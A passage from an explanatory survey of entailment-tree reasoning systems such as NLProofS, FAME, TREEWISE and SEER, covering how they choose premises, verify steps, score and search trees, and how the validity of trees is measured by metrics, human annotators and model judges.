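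The controller must reject many bad sentences, because each chosen pair goes through all three modules even if only one type of inference suits it. To train it for this, Hong and colleagues ran the modules on premises from gold steps. If a module's sentence differed too much from the gold conclusion, they used the resulting state as a negative example. The controller therefore partly serves as a verifier, though it scores a state as a whole and does not check whether an individual conclusion follows from its premises.

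The rule for stopping depends on the task. If every fact in the input belongs in the tree, MetGen continues until it has used them all. *RLET* (2022), a later system with a separate model for selecting sentences, does the same. This rule works only in tests where someone has already picked out the right facts.

### Valid steps and relevant steps

A good step must be valid and help prove the hypothesis. Yang and colleagues observed that stepwise systems tend to do better on one of these requirements and worse on the other, depending on whether the model that writes the conclusions is given the hypothesis.

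If it does, it tends to invent conclusions that lead to the hypothesis, as EntailmentWriter did with the new moon and June. Bostrom and colleagues attribute this to training, which encourages the model to reach the hypothesis but does not force it to use sound steps.

Without the hypothesis, the model cannot do this, but it also has no information about which conclusions will be useful. If the notebook-paper input also contained "paper is made from trees", the model could conclude that notebook paper is made from trees. This is valid but doesn't help show that the paper can be recycled. The iterative ProofWriter is the clearest example of this problem.

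One way around the problem is to use the hypothesis to choose premises but withhold it from the model that writes the conclusion. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) did this for ProofWriter's puzzles with three models. The first picks a rule and the second picks facts to go with it, and both receive the hypothesis. The third receives only the chosen rule and facts, and writes what follows from them. Almost everything FaiRR derived was part of the proof it needed, whereas much of what ProofWriter derived was irrelevant. But on the deeper proofs FaiRR missed about 5% of the necessary conclusions, mainly because the first model stopped too soon. ProofWriter missed none, since it derived every conclusion it could.

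SCSearch applies the same idea to EntailmentBank. It keeps a list of pairs of statements, and a scoring model selects which pair to try next. A T5 model then combines the two statements without access to the hypothesis. SCSearch pairs the new conclusion with the existing statements and adds those pairs to the list. Bostrom and colleagues tested the search with distractors in the input and a limit of 20 steps. It reached the correct hypothesis 47.4% of the time when the scoring model was trained with the hypothesis and 7.9% when it was trained without it. With ordinary sentences, then, some part of the system needs access to the hypothesis.

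| System | What chooses the premises | Input of the model that writes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (iterative) | the same model, without the hypothesis | all facts and rules |
| EntailmentWriter-Iter | the same model, with the hypothesis | the hypothesis and the available facts |
| IRGR | the same model, with the hypothesis | the hypothesis, retrieved facts and earlier steps |
| FaiRR | two separate models, with the hypothesis | only the chosen rule and facts |
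| SCSearch | a scoring model, with the hypothesis | only the two chosen statements |
| MetGen | the controller, with the hypothesis | forward: only the two chosen facts; backward: the target and one fact |

Yang and colleagues list MetGen among the systems that use the hypothesis to write intermediate conclusions. This is true of its backward modules, which need a target to work, but its forward modules receive only their premises. A backward module can easily write a convenient premise that nobody has established. To guard against this, the system must still derive the premise from the facts. This check is imperfect because MetGen completes a tree by matching the target to the most similar sentence it has, and that sentence may not mean quite the same thing.

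Yang and colleagues keep the hypothesis in the input so that the model writes relevant steps, and they use a verifier to reject invalid steps.

### Facts that a step uses but does not cite

A model that generates one step per call can still use facts it doesn't cite. In the first notebook-paper call, the input contains all three facts, so IRGR's generator could make the same mistake as EntailmentWriter and leave sent2 out of its citations. The next call would then treat int1 as established.

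Withholding the hypothesis does not prevent this either. Sanyal and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence in the input can make the iterative ProofWriter fail at a step it otherwise gets right. They took puzzles on which it had made errors and deleted every sentence that the step did not need. From "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter correctly derived that Chris is quiet. When they put back a third sentence, "Steve is blue", it derived that Dave is quiet and still cited the first two sentences, although none of the three mentions Dave. The experiment does not measure how common such errors are, because they picked puzzles that ProofWriter had already got wrong.

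Sanyal and colleagues think the order of the output is part of the problem. ProofWriter writes its conclusion before its citations, so the citations cannot guide the inference. IRGR and EntailmentWriter-Iter name their premises first, which should help, but they can still use the rest of the input when writing the conclusion.

A more effective remedy is to write the conclusion in a separate call that contains only the chosen premises. If a system chose sent1 and sent3, the model writing the conclusion would have no sentence in its input stating that paper is recyclable. The citations would also be accurate in one respect, because they would list exactly the sentences the model received. Hong and colleagues found a missing premise in 17% of the steps in EntailmentWriter's trees, compared with 2% in MetGen's. Separate calls also make the cause of a faulty step easier to find, because someone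 can check whether the system chose unsuitable premises or drew the wrong conclusion from suitable ones.

The model can still use what it learned in training. T5 may well have learned that paper is recyclable without needing sent2. The model also writes a conclusion even when its premises do not belong together. Bostrom and colleagues report that SCSearch combined "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" with the statement that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", and generated the conclusion that an earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly. Neither premise is about how fast earthquakes act. The model may have merely joined the two sentences, or it may have learned in training that earthquakes are fast.

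## How are steps checked and bad trees discarded?

A model asked for a conclusion will write one even when its premises don't support any, as SCSearch did with the earthquake. To produce valid trees, a system therefore needs a way to score steps and respond to low scores. NLProofS, TREEWISE and FAME score steps while building a tree, so they can drop a bad step and try another. RLET and SEER instead use scores during training, so that the model proposes fewer bad steps.

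### A verifier that receives one step at a time

In NLProofS, a system by Yang and colleagues, the prover is a T5 model that receives the hypothesis, the facts and the steps so far. In each call, it generates several candidates for the next step. A second model, the verifier, then scores each candidate's validity from 0 to 1.

The verifier receives only a step's conclusion and the premises the step cites. If the prover concludes that notebook paper is recyclable without citing "paper is recyclable", the verifier checks the step without that fact. It also doesn't receive the hypothesis, which could make a stray mention of June look reasonable.

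The verifier is based on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. To train it, Yang and colleagues needed both valid and invalid steps, but EntailmentBank contains only valid ones. They therefore wrote a program that spoils valid steps in three ways. Applied to the first step of the notebook-paper tree, it might produce these:

| Change | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
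| Remove a premise | paper is recyclable | notebook paper is recyclable |
| Swap a premise for a distractor | paper is recyclable; paper is made from trees | notebook paper is recyclable |
| Copy a premise as the conclusion | paper is recyclable; notebook paper is a kind of paper | paper is recyclable |

The copied step is logically valid, but labelling it invalid trains the verifier to reject repetition.

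This method needs no annotators, but the labels are crude. Most people would infer that notebook paper is recyclable from "paper is recyclable" alone, so the step in the first row would pass as ordinary textual entailment. Training on such examples pushes the verifier towards EntailmentBank's stricter standard, where every fact has to be stated. The spoiled steps may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a prover makes.

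Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, paid for human labels instead. An early version of their system wrote proofs of wrong answers, and crowdworkers labelled 3,391 of the resulting steps. One example is a proof that a rabbit has six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid but a premise is false, so the workers judged premises and inferences separately.

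### From step scores to a tree score

NLProofS scores each step by averaging the verifier's score with the probability that the prover gave the step. It then scores every sentence u in the tree with this rule:

```
score(u) = min(score of the step that derives u, scores of that step's premises)
```

Leaves score 1 because the task supplies them as true. The tree's score is the score of its root, which equals the lowest step score in the tree.

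If a tree has three steps that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the minimum is 0.6. Entailer multiplies the step scores, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. Because Entailer writes its own leaves, it also multiplies in a score for how likely each leaf is to be true. FAME takes the mean of the step scores, about 0.77.

If each score is the probability that a step is valid, the product is the probability that all three are valid, provided that errors are independent. They often won't be, since a model that misunderstands a word may make the same mistake in several steps. The minimum is the highest probability the whole tree could have of being valid, and the tree reaches it only if the other two steps are always valid when the weakest one is. The minimum can also be used just to rank trees by their worst step. This requires only that better steps get higher scores, whereas the product makes sense only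 if steps scored 0.6 are valid 60% of the time.

The rules also score long trees differently. A tree of ten steps at 0.95 each has a product of 0.599, which ranks it just below a single step at 0.6. That is reasonable if small doubts accumulate, but it also favours trees that skip intermediate conclusions, and those trees are harder to check. The same ten-step tree scores 0.95 under the minimum. The mean is the most lenient rule, giving 0.9 to a tree with nine steps scored 1 and one scored 0, even though the tree's conclusion may have no support.

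Yang and colleagues present the minimum as one simple option and did not test others.

### Searching for a better tree

Like MetGen, NLProofS can recover from a poor choice. It keeps a graph of the conclusions it has derived, with only the best derivation found so far for each. It fills the graph with a first tree, built by taking the prover's top suggestion each time, and then repeats the following:

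1. It samples part of the graph at random to serve as a partial tree.
2. The prover proposes several next steps for this partial tree, and the system scores them.
3. If a step reaches a new conclusion, the system adds it to the graph. If the conclusion is already there, the system keeps whichever derivation scores higher and updates the scores of everything that depends on it.

When a round changes nothing, the search ends and the system returns the best derivation of the hypothesis.

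Suppose the first tree has a step that derives "notebook paper is recyclable" from the wrong two premises and scores 0.4, and a last step that scores 0.9. The tree scores 0.4. If a later round derives the same sentence from the right premises with a score of 0.95, the system swaps in the new derivation without having to redo the last step, and the tree's score rises to 0.9.

The minimum rule also keeps circular arguments out of the graph. If the system used sentence A to derive sentence B, B cannot score higher than A. A step deriving A from B therefore cannot score higher than the existing derivation of A, so the system ignores it.

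On Task 2, 33.3% of the full system's trees matched the gold tree, compared with 31.8% without the search. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that searching helps, although people also judged more of the steps valid with the search. The gain depended on combining the prover's and verifier's scores. With only the prover's scores, 31.9% of trees matched, and with only the verifier's, 29.7% did. Searching doubled the time per question, from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds.

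The verifier made a much bigger difference when the hypothesis could be false. Yang and colleagues also tested NLProofS on logic puzzles like ProofWriter's, where the facts may prove a statement, disprove it or do neither. NLProofS tries to prove both the statement and its negation, then compares the two proofs' scores to decide. It was right 99.3% of the time, but only 67.0% without the verifier's scores. A prover trained only on valid steps is never trained to give invalid ones a low score.

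The same was true on EntailmentBank when some hypotheses came with facts from unrelated questions. EntailmentWriter scored 53 with Task 1 inputs and 65 with Task 2 inputs, where 50 is chance, while NLProofS scored 82 and 91. But this test is easy because the mismatched facts share few words with the hypothesis. A classifier trained specifically for the test solved it almost perfectly.

### Better proposals or a better verifier?

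To find out which component limited NLProofS's performance, Yang and colleagues replaced each with an idealised version that had access to the gold tree and tested these versions on the Task 2 development questions. The idealised prover generates its usual candidates plus every gold step whose premises are already available. The idealised verifier gives every gold step a score of 1.

| Prover | Verifier | Overall AllCorrect |
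|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 37.1% |
| ordinary | idealised | 37.9% |
| idealised | ordinary | 66.3% |
| idealised | idealised | 75.2% |

The idealised verifier added only 0.8 points by itself, while the idealised prover added 29.2. Adding the verifier after the prover gained a further 8.9 points.

A verifier can only choose among the steps the prover proposes. If the prover never proposes combining "paper is recyclable" with "notebook paper is a kind of paper", even a perfect verifier can only reject the other candidates, which would prevent a bad tree without producing a good one. When the good step is among the candidates, the verifier can select it, which is why it helped more alongside the idealised prover.

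The experiment probably exaggerates the gap, though. The score counts matches with the gold tree, and the idealised prover supplies the annotators' own steps, so some of the 29.2 points must come from the prover being given the annotators' choice among several valid trees. The idealised verifier recognises gold steps but can still misjudge a step that differs slightly from one. A verifier that caught every invalid step could make many trees more valid without making them match the gold trees.

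Yang and colleagues conclude that a prover should generate varied candidate steps, even if many are wrong, because the verifier can remove the bad ones. Their own prover produced little variety, often listing the same two premises in both orders as if they were different steps.

Generating more candidates also adds risk, because each invalid one is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake. A search for the highest score will tend to find steps that the verifier overrates, so wider searches depend more on a verifier that rarely accepts bad steps.

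### NELLIE and TREEWISE: working down from the answer

NLProofS works from the facts up to the hypothesis. NELLIE and its successor TREEWISE start from the hypothesis and look for premises that would establish it, then for premises that would establish those, until they reach sentences that a source supports.

Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, built their system in Prolog, a programming language that proves a goal by reducing it to smaller goals. NELLIE has three ways to prove a sentence:

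- It can find a fact in the corpus that entails the sentence.
- A language model can write two premises that together entail it, and NELLIE then tries to prove both.
- NELLIE can retrieve one premise from the corpus and have the model write the other, which leaves only one to prove.

Entailment classifiers check every match and every pair of premises, and those that fail are abandoned. NELLIE scores a finished tree by its weakest step. For a multiple-choice question, it tries to prove each option and picks the one with the best tree. The corpus lacks details specific to a question, so NELLIE also treats the question's text, except for the last sentence, as a fact.

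Requiring every leaf to have a source makes the search much larger. A hypothesis can be broken up in many sensible ways, but few lead to sentences in the corpus. Weir and colleagues say that NELLIE has to search through hundreds or thousands of sets of premises, whereas Entailer, which can stop at any statement its own model rates as true, searches through a couple of dozen at most.

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, introduced TREEWISE. NELLIE needed a corpus of tidy single-sentence facts and models trained for the subject. TREEWISE prompts ChatGPT instead and can use ordinary Wikipedia passages. For each sentence it has to prove, it does the following:

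1. It retrieves up to 30 passages and checks whether any of them entails the sentence. If one does, the sentence becomes a leaf.
2. It checks whether the sentence paraphrases one that it has already tried, so that it does not repeat the work.
3. ChatGPT writes about 30 inferences from the passages, which might be useful as premises.
4. ChatGPT proposes 40 sets of premises for the sentence, or 80 if the sentence is the original hypothesis. Some of the prompts encourage it to use the inferences from the passages.
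5. The system merges sets that mean the same thing.
6. Entailment classifiers filter out sets that do not support the sentence.
7. The system repeats the process for each premise in the remaining sets.

The search ends after it has expanded 80 sentences, or when it has a tree that no unfinished branch could beat.

For the notebook-paper hypothesis, TREEWISE might propose "notebook paper is recyclable" and "recyclable materials can be recycled many times". If a passage supports the second sentence, that sentence becomes a leaf. TREEWISE would then have to break down "notebook paper is recyclable", perhaps into the two facts from the original tree. If it found no source for one of them, that branch would fail even though the reasoning was sound.

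The filter has to reject many sets of premises, because the model writes them to fit a conclusion it already has. When Weir and colleagues graded about 1,000 sets written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, roughly three in four failed their rubric. They designed the filter to be strict because accepting a bad set wastes time on proving its premises and may produce a bad tree, while the system can usually try other sets if it rejects a good one.

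On science questions, 68% of the sets that the most precise trained filter accepted were good, and it kept 57% of all the good sets. If 10 of 40 proposed sets were good, this filter would let through about six good sets and three bad ones. With dozens of sentences to expand, some bad sets are likely to survive. Finding a source for every leaf will not catch them either, because well-documented premises can still fail to support a conclusion.

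### FAME: looking ahead

A step can be valid without helping to reach the conclusion. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* that earlier systems judged each step too much by itself, without considering what could follow from it. Their system, FAME, tries out possible continuations before it chooses a tree.

FAME has a controller that chooses among three kinds of action. It can retrieve more facts, combine chosen premises into a conclusion, or stop. To decide between actions, FAME runs 30 simulations, each of which follows a path through the actions tried so far and then executes one new action. At each point on the path, it takes the action a with the highest value of

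```
Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(visits to this state) / (1 + visits to a)
```

Q(a) reflects how good the action's results have been so far, and P(a) is the probability the controller initially gave it. The constant c is 0.2. At first, the second term dominates, so FAME tries the actions to which the controller gave the highest probability. As an action is visited more, this term shrinks and the action's results count for more.

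After executing a new action, FAME scores the partial tree and uses the score to update the values of the actions that led to it. An earlier action gets credit for the best action available after it, because one good continuation is enough. A step that looks unremarkable can therefore receive a high value if it makes a good tree possible.

FAME scores a partial tree by averaging two numbers, the mean validity of its steps according to a verifier and a measure of how well its final conclusion supports the hypothesis. It does this for every answer option and picks the option with the best final score.

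One of the paper's examples shows how averaging can keep a tree's score well above zero despite a bad step. The question asks how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. For the wrong option of 7 days, FAME combined the fact that an orbit takes one month with the fact that one week is 7 days, and derived the conclusion that an orbit takes 7 days. The verifier scored this step 0.0009, but the conclusion matched the hypothesis perfectly and scored 1 for support, so the tree got 0.50. FAME then averaged this with the controller's own probability that the hypothesis is proved, 0.0084, to get a final score of 0.25. Multiplying the scores instead would have given almost zero.

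Looking ahead improved the answers. With the same budget of 30 actions, FAME answered 67.7% of the development questions correctly, compared with 59.1% when it followed the controller's first choice. A beam search, which keeps the three best partial trees at each stage, got 64.2%.

The verifier still accepted some invalid steps. Hong and colleagues examined 50 questions that FAME got wrong and traced 40% of the errors to an invalid step. In one such step, the premises were that planting trees has a positive impact on an environment and that a negative impact is the opposite of a positive one, and the conclusion was that planting a tree has a negative impact.

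Such mistakes can also get into the training data. Hong and colleagues trained the controller partly on its own trees, keeping only those that scored above 0.98. Of the 100 kept trees they checked, 61 were the same as the gold tree, 30 were different but valid, and 9 were invalid.

### RLET and SEER: training with rewards

RLET and SEER use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts to increase its reward. Both first learn from individual gold steps, then build whole trees and receive rewards based on how these compare with the gold trees.

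In *RLET*, a model selects two sentences at each step. A program matches every step in the finished tree to the gold step whose leaves overlap most with its own. If the step has the same premises as that gold step, it earns a reward of 1, and otherwise −1. Each step also gets a share of the rewards that come after it, since an early choice affects what is possible later. The total for step k is called its return:

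```
return(k) = r(k) + γ r(k+1) + γ² r(k+2) + ...
```

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to later steps.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, point out that this formula treats a tree as if it were a chain. Suppose steps A and B are on separate branches and step C combines their conclusions. A is correct and earns 1. B uses a wrong premise and earns −1, and so does C as a result. With γ = 0.95, the return for A depends on the order in which the model wrote the steps:

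| Order | Return for A in a chain | Return for A in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 − 0.95 − 0.9025 = −0.85 | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |

In the first order, the chain formula penalises A for a mistake on another branch. SEER instead passes rewards down the tree, so A shares only in the result of C, which uses its conclusion. (The table uses the actual rewards to keep the example simple. SEER trains a second network to estimate future rewards.)

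SEER also distinguishes between wrong steps and unnecessary ones, giving −1 to a wrong step in the final tree and −0.5 to a step that the final tree never uses. Chen and colleagues reason that a model has to explore, and that exploring should be penalized less than a real error. They tested each idea on Task 3, where 12.9% of SEER's trees matched the gold tree. This fell to 12.3% when unnecessary steps were penalized as heavily as wrong ones, to 11.1% with the chain formula and to 9.1% without reinforcement learning.

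The rewards in both systems measure agreement with the annotators rather than validity itself, so a valid step that the annotators did not use earns −1. The rewards also depend only on which facts a step combines, not on how its conclusion is worded. RLET's default training forms each conclusion by joining the two premises with "and", and a separate model writes proper conclusions once the tree is complete.

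Neither system has a verifier to reject bad steps when it builds a tree for a new question. Chen and colleagues examined 50 faulty SEER trees from Task 2 and found that SEER had chosen or combined the wrong premises in 62% of them. In another 18%, it had stopped too early, in some cases because the model that writes conclusions had gone straight to the hypothesis. A verifier might have caught some of these errors.

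Doing without a search makes SEER fast. Chen and colleagues report that it takes 3.91 seconds per tree, compared with 9.34 for RLET and 30.77 for FAME. But they did not rerun the other two systems, and they ran SEER on Nvidia A100 processors, which are much faster than the T4s used for RLET or the RTX 3090s used for FAME. FAME also has to choose an answer, while on EntailmentBank's tree-building tasks SEER and RLET are given the correct answer and only have to explain it. FAME's 30.77 seconds is the time for one answer option, so a question with four options would take about two minutes.

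## How is the validity of a tree measured?

Most papers on entailment trees report Overall AllCorrect, a metric that a program can compute quickly but that marks valid trees wrong when they differ from the gold tree. Researchers can instead ask people or another language model whether each step follows, but people often disagree with each other, and the model tends to accept too many steps.

### Matching the gold tree

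Dalvi and colleagues designed the standard scoring. Models number and word their conclusions differently from the annotators, so the program first matches conclusions by their leaves. For each conclusion in the generated tree, it collects all the leaves underneath and finds the gold conclusion whose leaves overlap most with them. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of leaves the two conclusions share divided by the number that appear under either. If one conclusion rests on sent1 and sent2 and the other on sent1, sent2 and sent3, their similarity is 2/3.

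The program then makes three comparisons:

- **Leaves:** Does the tree use the same facts as the gold tree?
- **Steps:** Does each step have exactly the same premises as the corresponding gold step?
- **Intermediate conclusions:** Does each conclusion mean roughly the same as the corresponding gold conclusion? BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are, has to give the pair a score above 0.28.

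Each comparison produces an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the generated tree is in the gold tree) with recall (how much of the gold tree the model generated). A tree counts as AllCorrect on a comparison if its F1 is 1, and as Overall AllCorrect if its F1 is 1 on all three comparisons.

Dalvi and colleagues chose the BLEURT threshold of 0.28 using some of the 300 sentence pairs they had labelled by hand. They report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, so about one good conclusion in eight fails and one bad conclusion in five passes. If a tree has two good intermediate conclusions and BLEURT's errors are independent, both pass about 77% of the time.

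### One step or two

Suppose the annotators had combined the three notebook-paper facts in a single step, while a model used two:

```
gold tree:     sent1 & sent2 & sent3 -> hypot
model's tree:  sent1 & sent2 -> int1: notebook paper is recyclable;
               int1 & sent3 -> hypot
```

The model's tree scores 100% for leaves but 0% for steps, because neither of its steps has the gold step's three premises, so it fails overall. The tree is still valid, and probably easier to check, since each step is smaller. Dalvi and colleagues give a larger example, about a melting bar of chocolate, in which the model's tree and the gold tree are both valid and have identical leaves, but the model's tree again scores 0% for steps.

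This can put a system at a disadvantage. MetGen only generates steps with two premises, so it cannot match the 26% of test trees that contain a step with three or more, however good its reasoning is.

To estimate the size of the error, Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 of EntailmentWriter's Task 1 trees themselves and accepted 58%. The automatic score for the whole test set was 35.6% at the time (35.3% in the updated paper). With 50 trees, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, but even the low end, about 44%, is well above the automatic score.

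Hong and colleagues had students judge trees from three systems on 100 questions, for both Task 1 and Task 2. The automatic score was too low every time, by 5 to 17 points. Because the error varies, it can hide differences between systems. On Task 1, the three systems' automatic scores were within one point of each other, while their scores from the students differed by up to seven points.

### When the scores are too high

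The separate score for intermediate conclusions can also be too high. One reason was a bug in the official scoring program, which Hong and colleagues found and fixed. The program counted all of a tree's intermediate conclusions as correct if precision was perfect, even if recall was not. A model that wrote one good conclusion and left out two others would therefore have received full marks.

The published figure for EntailmentWriter on Task 2 was 53.2%. Dalvi and colleagues give 31.5% in the updated version of their paper, presumably because of this correction. Overall AllCorrect stayed at 25.6%, since a tree with missing conclusions would also fail on its steps.

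A second problem is that the alignment lets several generated conclusions correspond to the same gold conclusion without any penalty. The program also counts the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion, even though the model received it as input. Hong and colleagues give an example in which a model combined a useful fact with a distractor and drew a conclusion that did not follow. The program aligned this conclusion with the hypothesis and, because the wording was similar enough, gave the tree a perfect score for its intermediate conclusions, although it scored 0 for its steps. For this reason, Hong and colleagues rely mainly on the AllCorrect scores and on human judgement.

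### Human judges

The students in Hong and colleagues' study labeled each step as valid, unsupported, repeating a premise, or missing a premise that was available elsewhere in the input. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85 for steps and 0.76 for whole trees, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Annotators in other projects have agreed much less. Weir and colleagues looked at the labels that Tafjord and colleagues collected for Entailer, and at a larger set that Clark and colleagues collected for steps written by GPT-3. Annotators gave the same label 70% of the time in the first set and 61% in the second. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was only 0.34 and 0.31.

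Weir and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the instructions, which asked little more than whether the reasoning "goes wrong". Annotators had to decide for themselves whether a step must be strictly valid or only reasonable. Clark and colleagues built *BaRDa* from only the steps on which annotators agreed most. That makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the borderline steps, which a judge is most likely to get wrong.

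### A more detailed rubric

To make annotators more consistent, Weir and colleagues borrowed three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, and added a fourth, redundancy. They used these to build a dataset called RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment). Annotators rate each step on scales from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Applies to | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | each premise | Does the truth of this premise make a difference to the conclusion? |
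| Acceptability | each premise | Is the premise true? |
| Redundancy | each premise | Would the argument be just as strong without this premise, given the others? |
| Sufficiency | the whole step | Do the premises together make it reasonable to believe the conclusion? |

More than 30 conditions link the sufficiency rating to the other ratings. For example, if any premise gets 3 or lower for relevance, truth or redundancy, the step can get at most 4 for sufficiency. A step passes with a 4 or 5. A 4 allows only a small flaw, such as an unnecessary third premise or a minor gap that an ordinary reader would fill.

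One step in the dataset is meant to show that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that changes in the canyon's landscape include widening, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. The premises and conclusion are all true, but the step gets a 2 because the premises don't show that erosion caused the widening, and the third adds very little.

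Four of the paper's authors annotated about 1,000 steps, with two people rating each one. They agreed 79% of the time, and alpha rose to 0.53. The rubric probably accounts for much of the improvement, but these annotators had also written the conditions together and practised on shared examples, so someone new to the rubric might be less consistent. After measuring agreement, the annotators discussed the steps that one person had passed and the other had failed, and attributed most of these disagreements to slips such as overlooking a condition.

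Only 27% of these model-written steps passed. Of all the steps, 49% had at least one irrelevant premise and 36% had at least one redundant premise. Among the steps that annotators also rated for truth, 28% had a false premise. These figures cover candidate steps from a search, including some for wrong answers, so they do not measure how often a finished tree contains a bad step.

A valid step can still receive a low sufficiency rating. On the science questions, a step with a false premise fails even if its conclusion follows, so the valid argument about magnets and wooden pencils in *BaRDa* would fail. No step supporting a wrong science answer passed.

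The other questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Annotators did not rate truth for these questions, because they could hardly be expected to know facts like an actor's year of birth. Some steps for wrong answers did pass. Sufficiency is therefore closer to pure validity on HotpotQA than on science questions, where it combines validity with truth.

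### Are the human-written explanations valid?

Comparing trees with a gold standard makes sense only if the gold standard is good. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, tested the quality of human-written explanations in three datasets. These were WorldTree, the source of most of EntailmentBank's facts; QASC, where two facts explain the answer to a science question; and e-SNLI, which has short explanations of why one sentence follows from another.

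Annotators translated each explanation and its answer into formal logic, then checked whether the answer followed:

| | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise needed | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% |
| Valid, but with unnecessary premises | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Invalid because of a logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
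| No discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% |

Averaged over the three datasets, 57.7% of the explanations were invalid. (Valentino and colleagues say they sampled 100 explanations from each dataset, but the percentages fit samples of 49, 51 and 51.)

Formal logic is a strict standard for such explanations. For example, WorldTree includes a question about which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type, and the explanation is that seed type is inherited, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. These facts don't strictly entail the answer, because they don't rule out that the environment also affects inherited characteristics.

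Valentino and colleagues charitably read the last fact as saying that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. Even then, the argument is formally invalid. The question is about *changes in* the environment, and no fact links these to the environment itself, though few readers would notice the gap.

By the formal standard, 39% of the WorldTree explanations are valid. The figure rises to 78% if a reader may add one plausible premise. This looser standard is closer to textual entailment, and EntailmentBank's trees should score higher by it, since its annotators could add missing facts and a second person reviewed the steps. But the other 22% of WorldTree explanations had faults that no obvious premise would fix, although people had written them carefully. Even with these standards, two annotators who checked the same explanation chose the same category only 72% of the time.

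### Model judges

Careful annotation is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model to judge the steps. In Weir and colleagues' tree integrity score, GPT-4 rates each step using the RDTE rubric, and the tree receives its lowest step rating. This requires no gold tree, so a model can use different leaves or a different structure without lowering its score.

The score is only as reliable as GPT-4's ratings. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4's and humans' ratings of the steps was 0.61 on science questions and 0.44 on HotpotQA (1 would mean they ranked the steps identically). On science questions, GPT-4 accepted 90% of the good steps, but only 55% of the steps it accepted were good.

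Taking the lowest step rating also penalizes long trees. If the judge wrongly rejects one good step, the whole tree fails, and a longer tree gives the judge more chances to make that mistake. A comparison between systems that write trees of different lengths would need to account for this.

There is also a risk of circularity. Weir and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to train a filter for their system, TREEWISE, and then used GPT-4 to score the resulting trees. A higher score could mean that the trees are more valid, or partly that the filter has learned to keep whatever GPT-4 rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake.

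### Mistaking plausible conclusions for valid ones

Models often confuse whether a conclusion follows with whether it is true, as GPT-4 did on *BaRDa*. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One valid example has a false conclusion that follows from its premises: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. An invalid example has a true conclusion that does not follow: no dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines.

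These are the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered directly and when it reasoned first:

| Syllogism | Correct, answering directly | Correct, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise the confusion as a "content effect", the average of two gaps in accuracy. For direct answers, the gap was 39.1 points on valid syllogisms and 30.5 on invalid ones, for a content effect of 0.348. A model that ignored plausibility would score 0. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 when the models reasoned first.

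They also found a probable cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, which gave a "direction" for validity. They did the same for true and false statements. The two directions were similar, and pushing a model's activity along the direction for truth could change its verdict on validity. They suspect the similarity comes from training, because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises.

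This bias is a particular problem for entailment trees because a tree that explains a correct answer consists mostly of true sentences, so its invalid steps usually have true conclusions, as in the third row of the table. When it answered directly, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about a third of such steps, compared with 2% of invalid steps with false conclusions. Psychologists showed in the 1980s that people have the same bias, so human labels may also be affected.

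A judge that reasons before giving its verdict should be less biased. Researchers have also begun to penalise the bias directly. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition in which systems judged the validity of syllogisms with plausible and implausible content. Each system's final score was its accuracy divided by a number that grows with its content effect, which is how much plausibility sways its judgements.

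### How well newer judges do

Results for newer judges depend heavily on the kind of reasoning. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, used GPT-4.1-mini to judge steps in formal-logic problems. They checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found that over 98% were right, both on whether a step was valid and on whether it applied only one rule. They could therefore use the judge, rather than a comparison with a gold proof, to report the share of solutions in which every step was valid. Such problems have explicit premises and exact rules, so there is little room to disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

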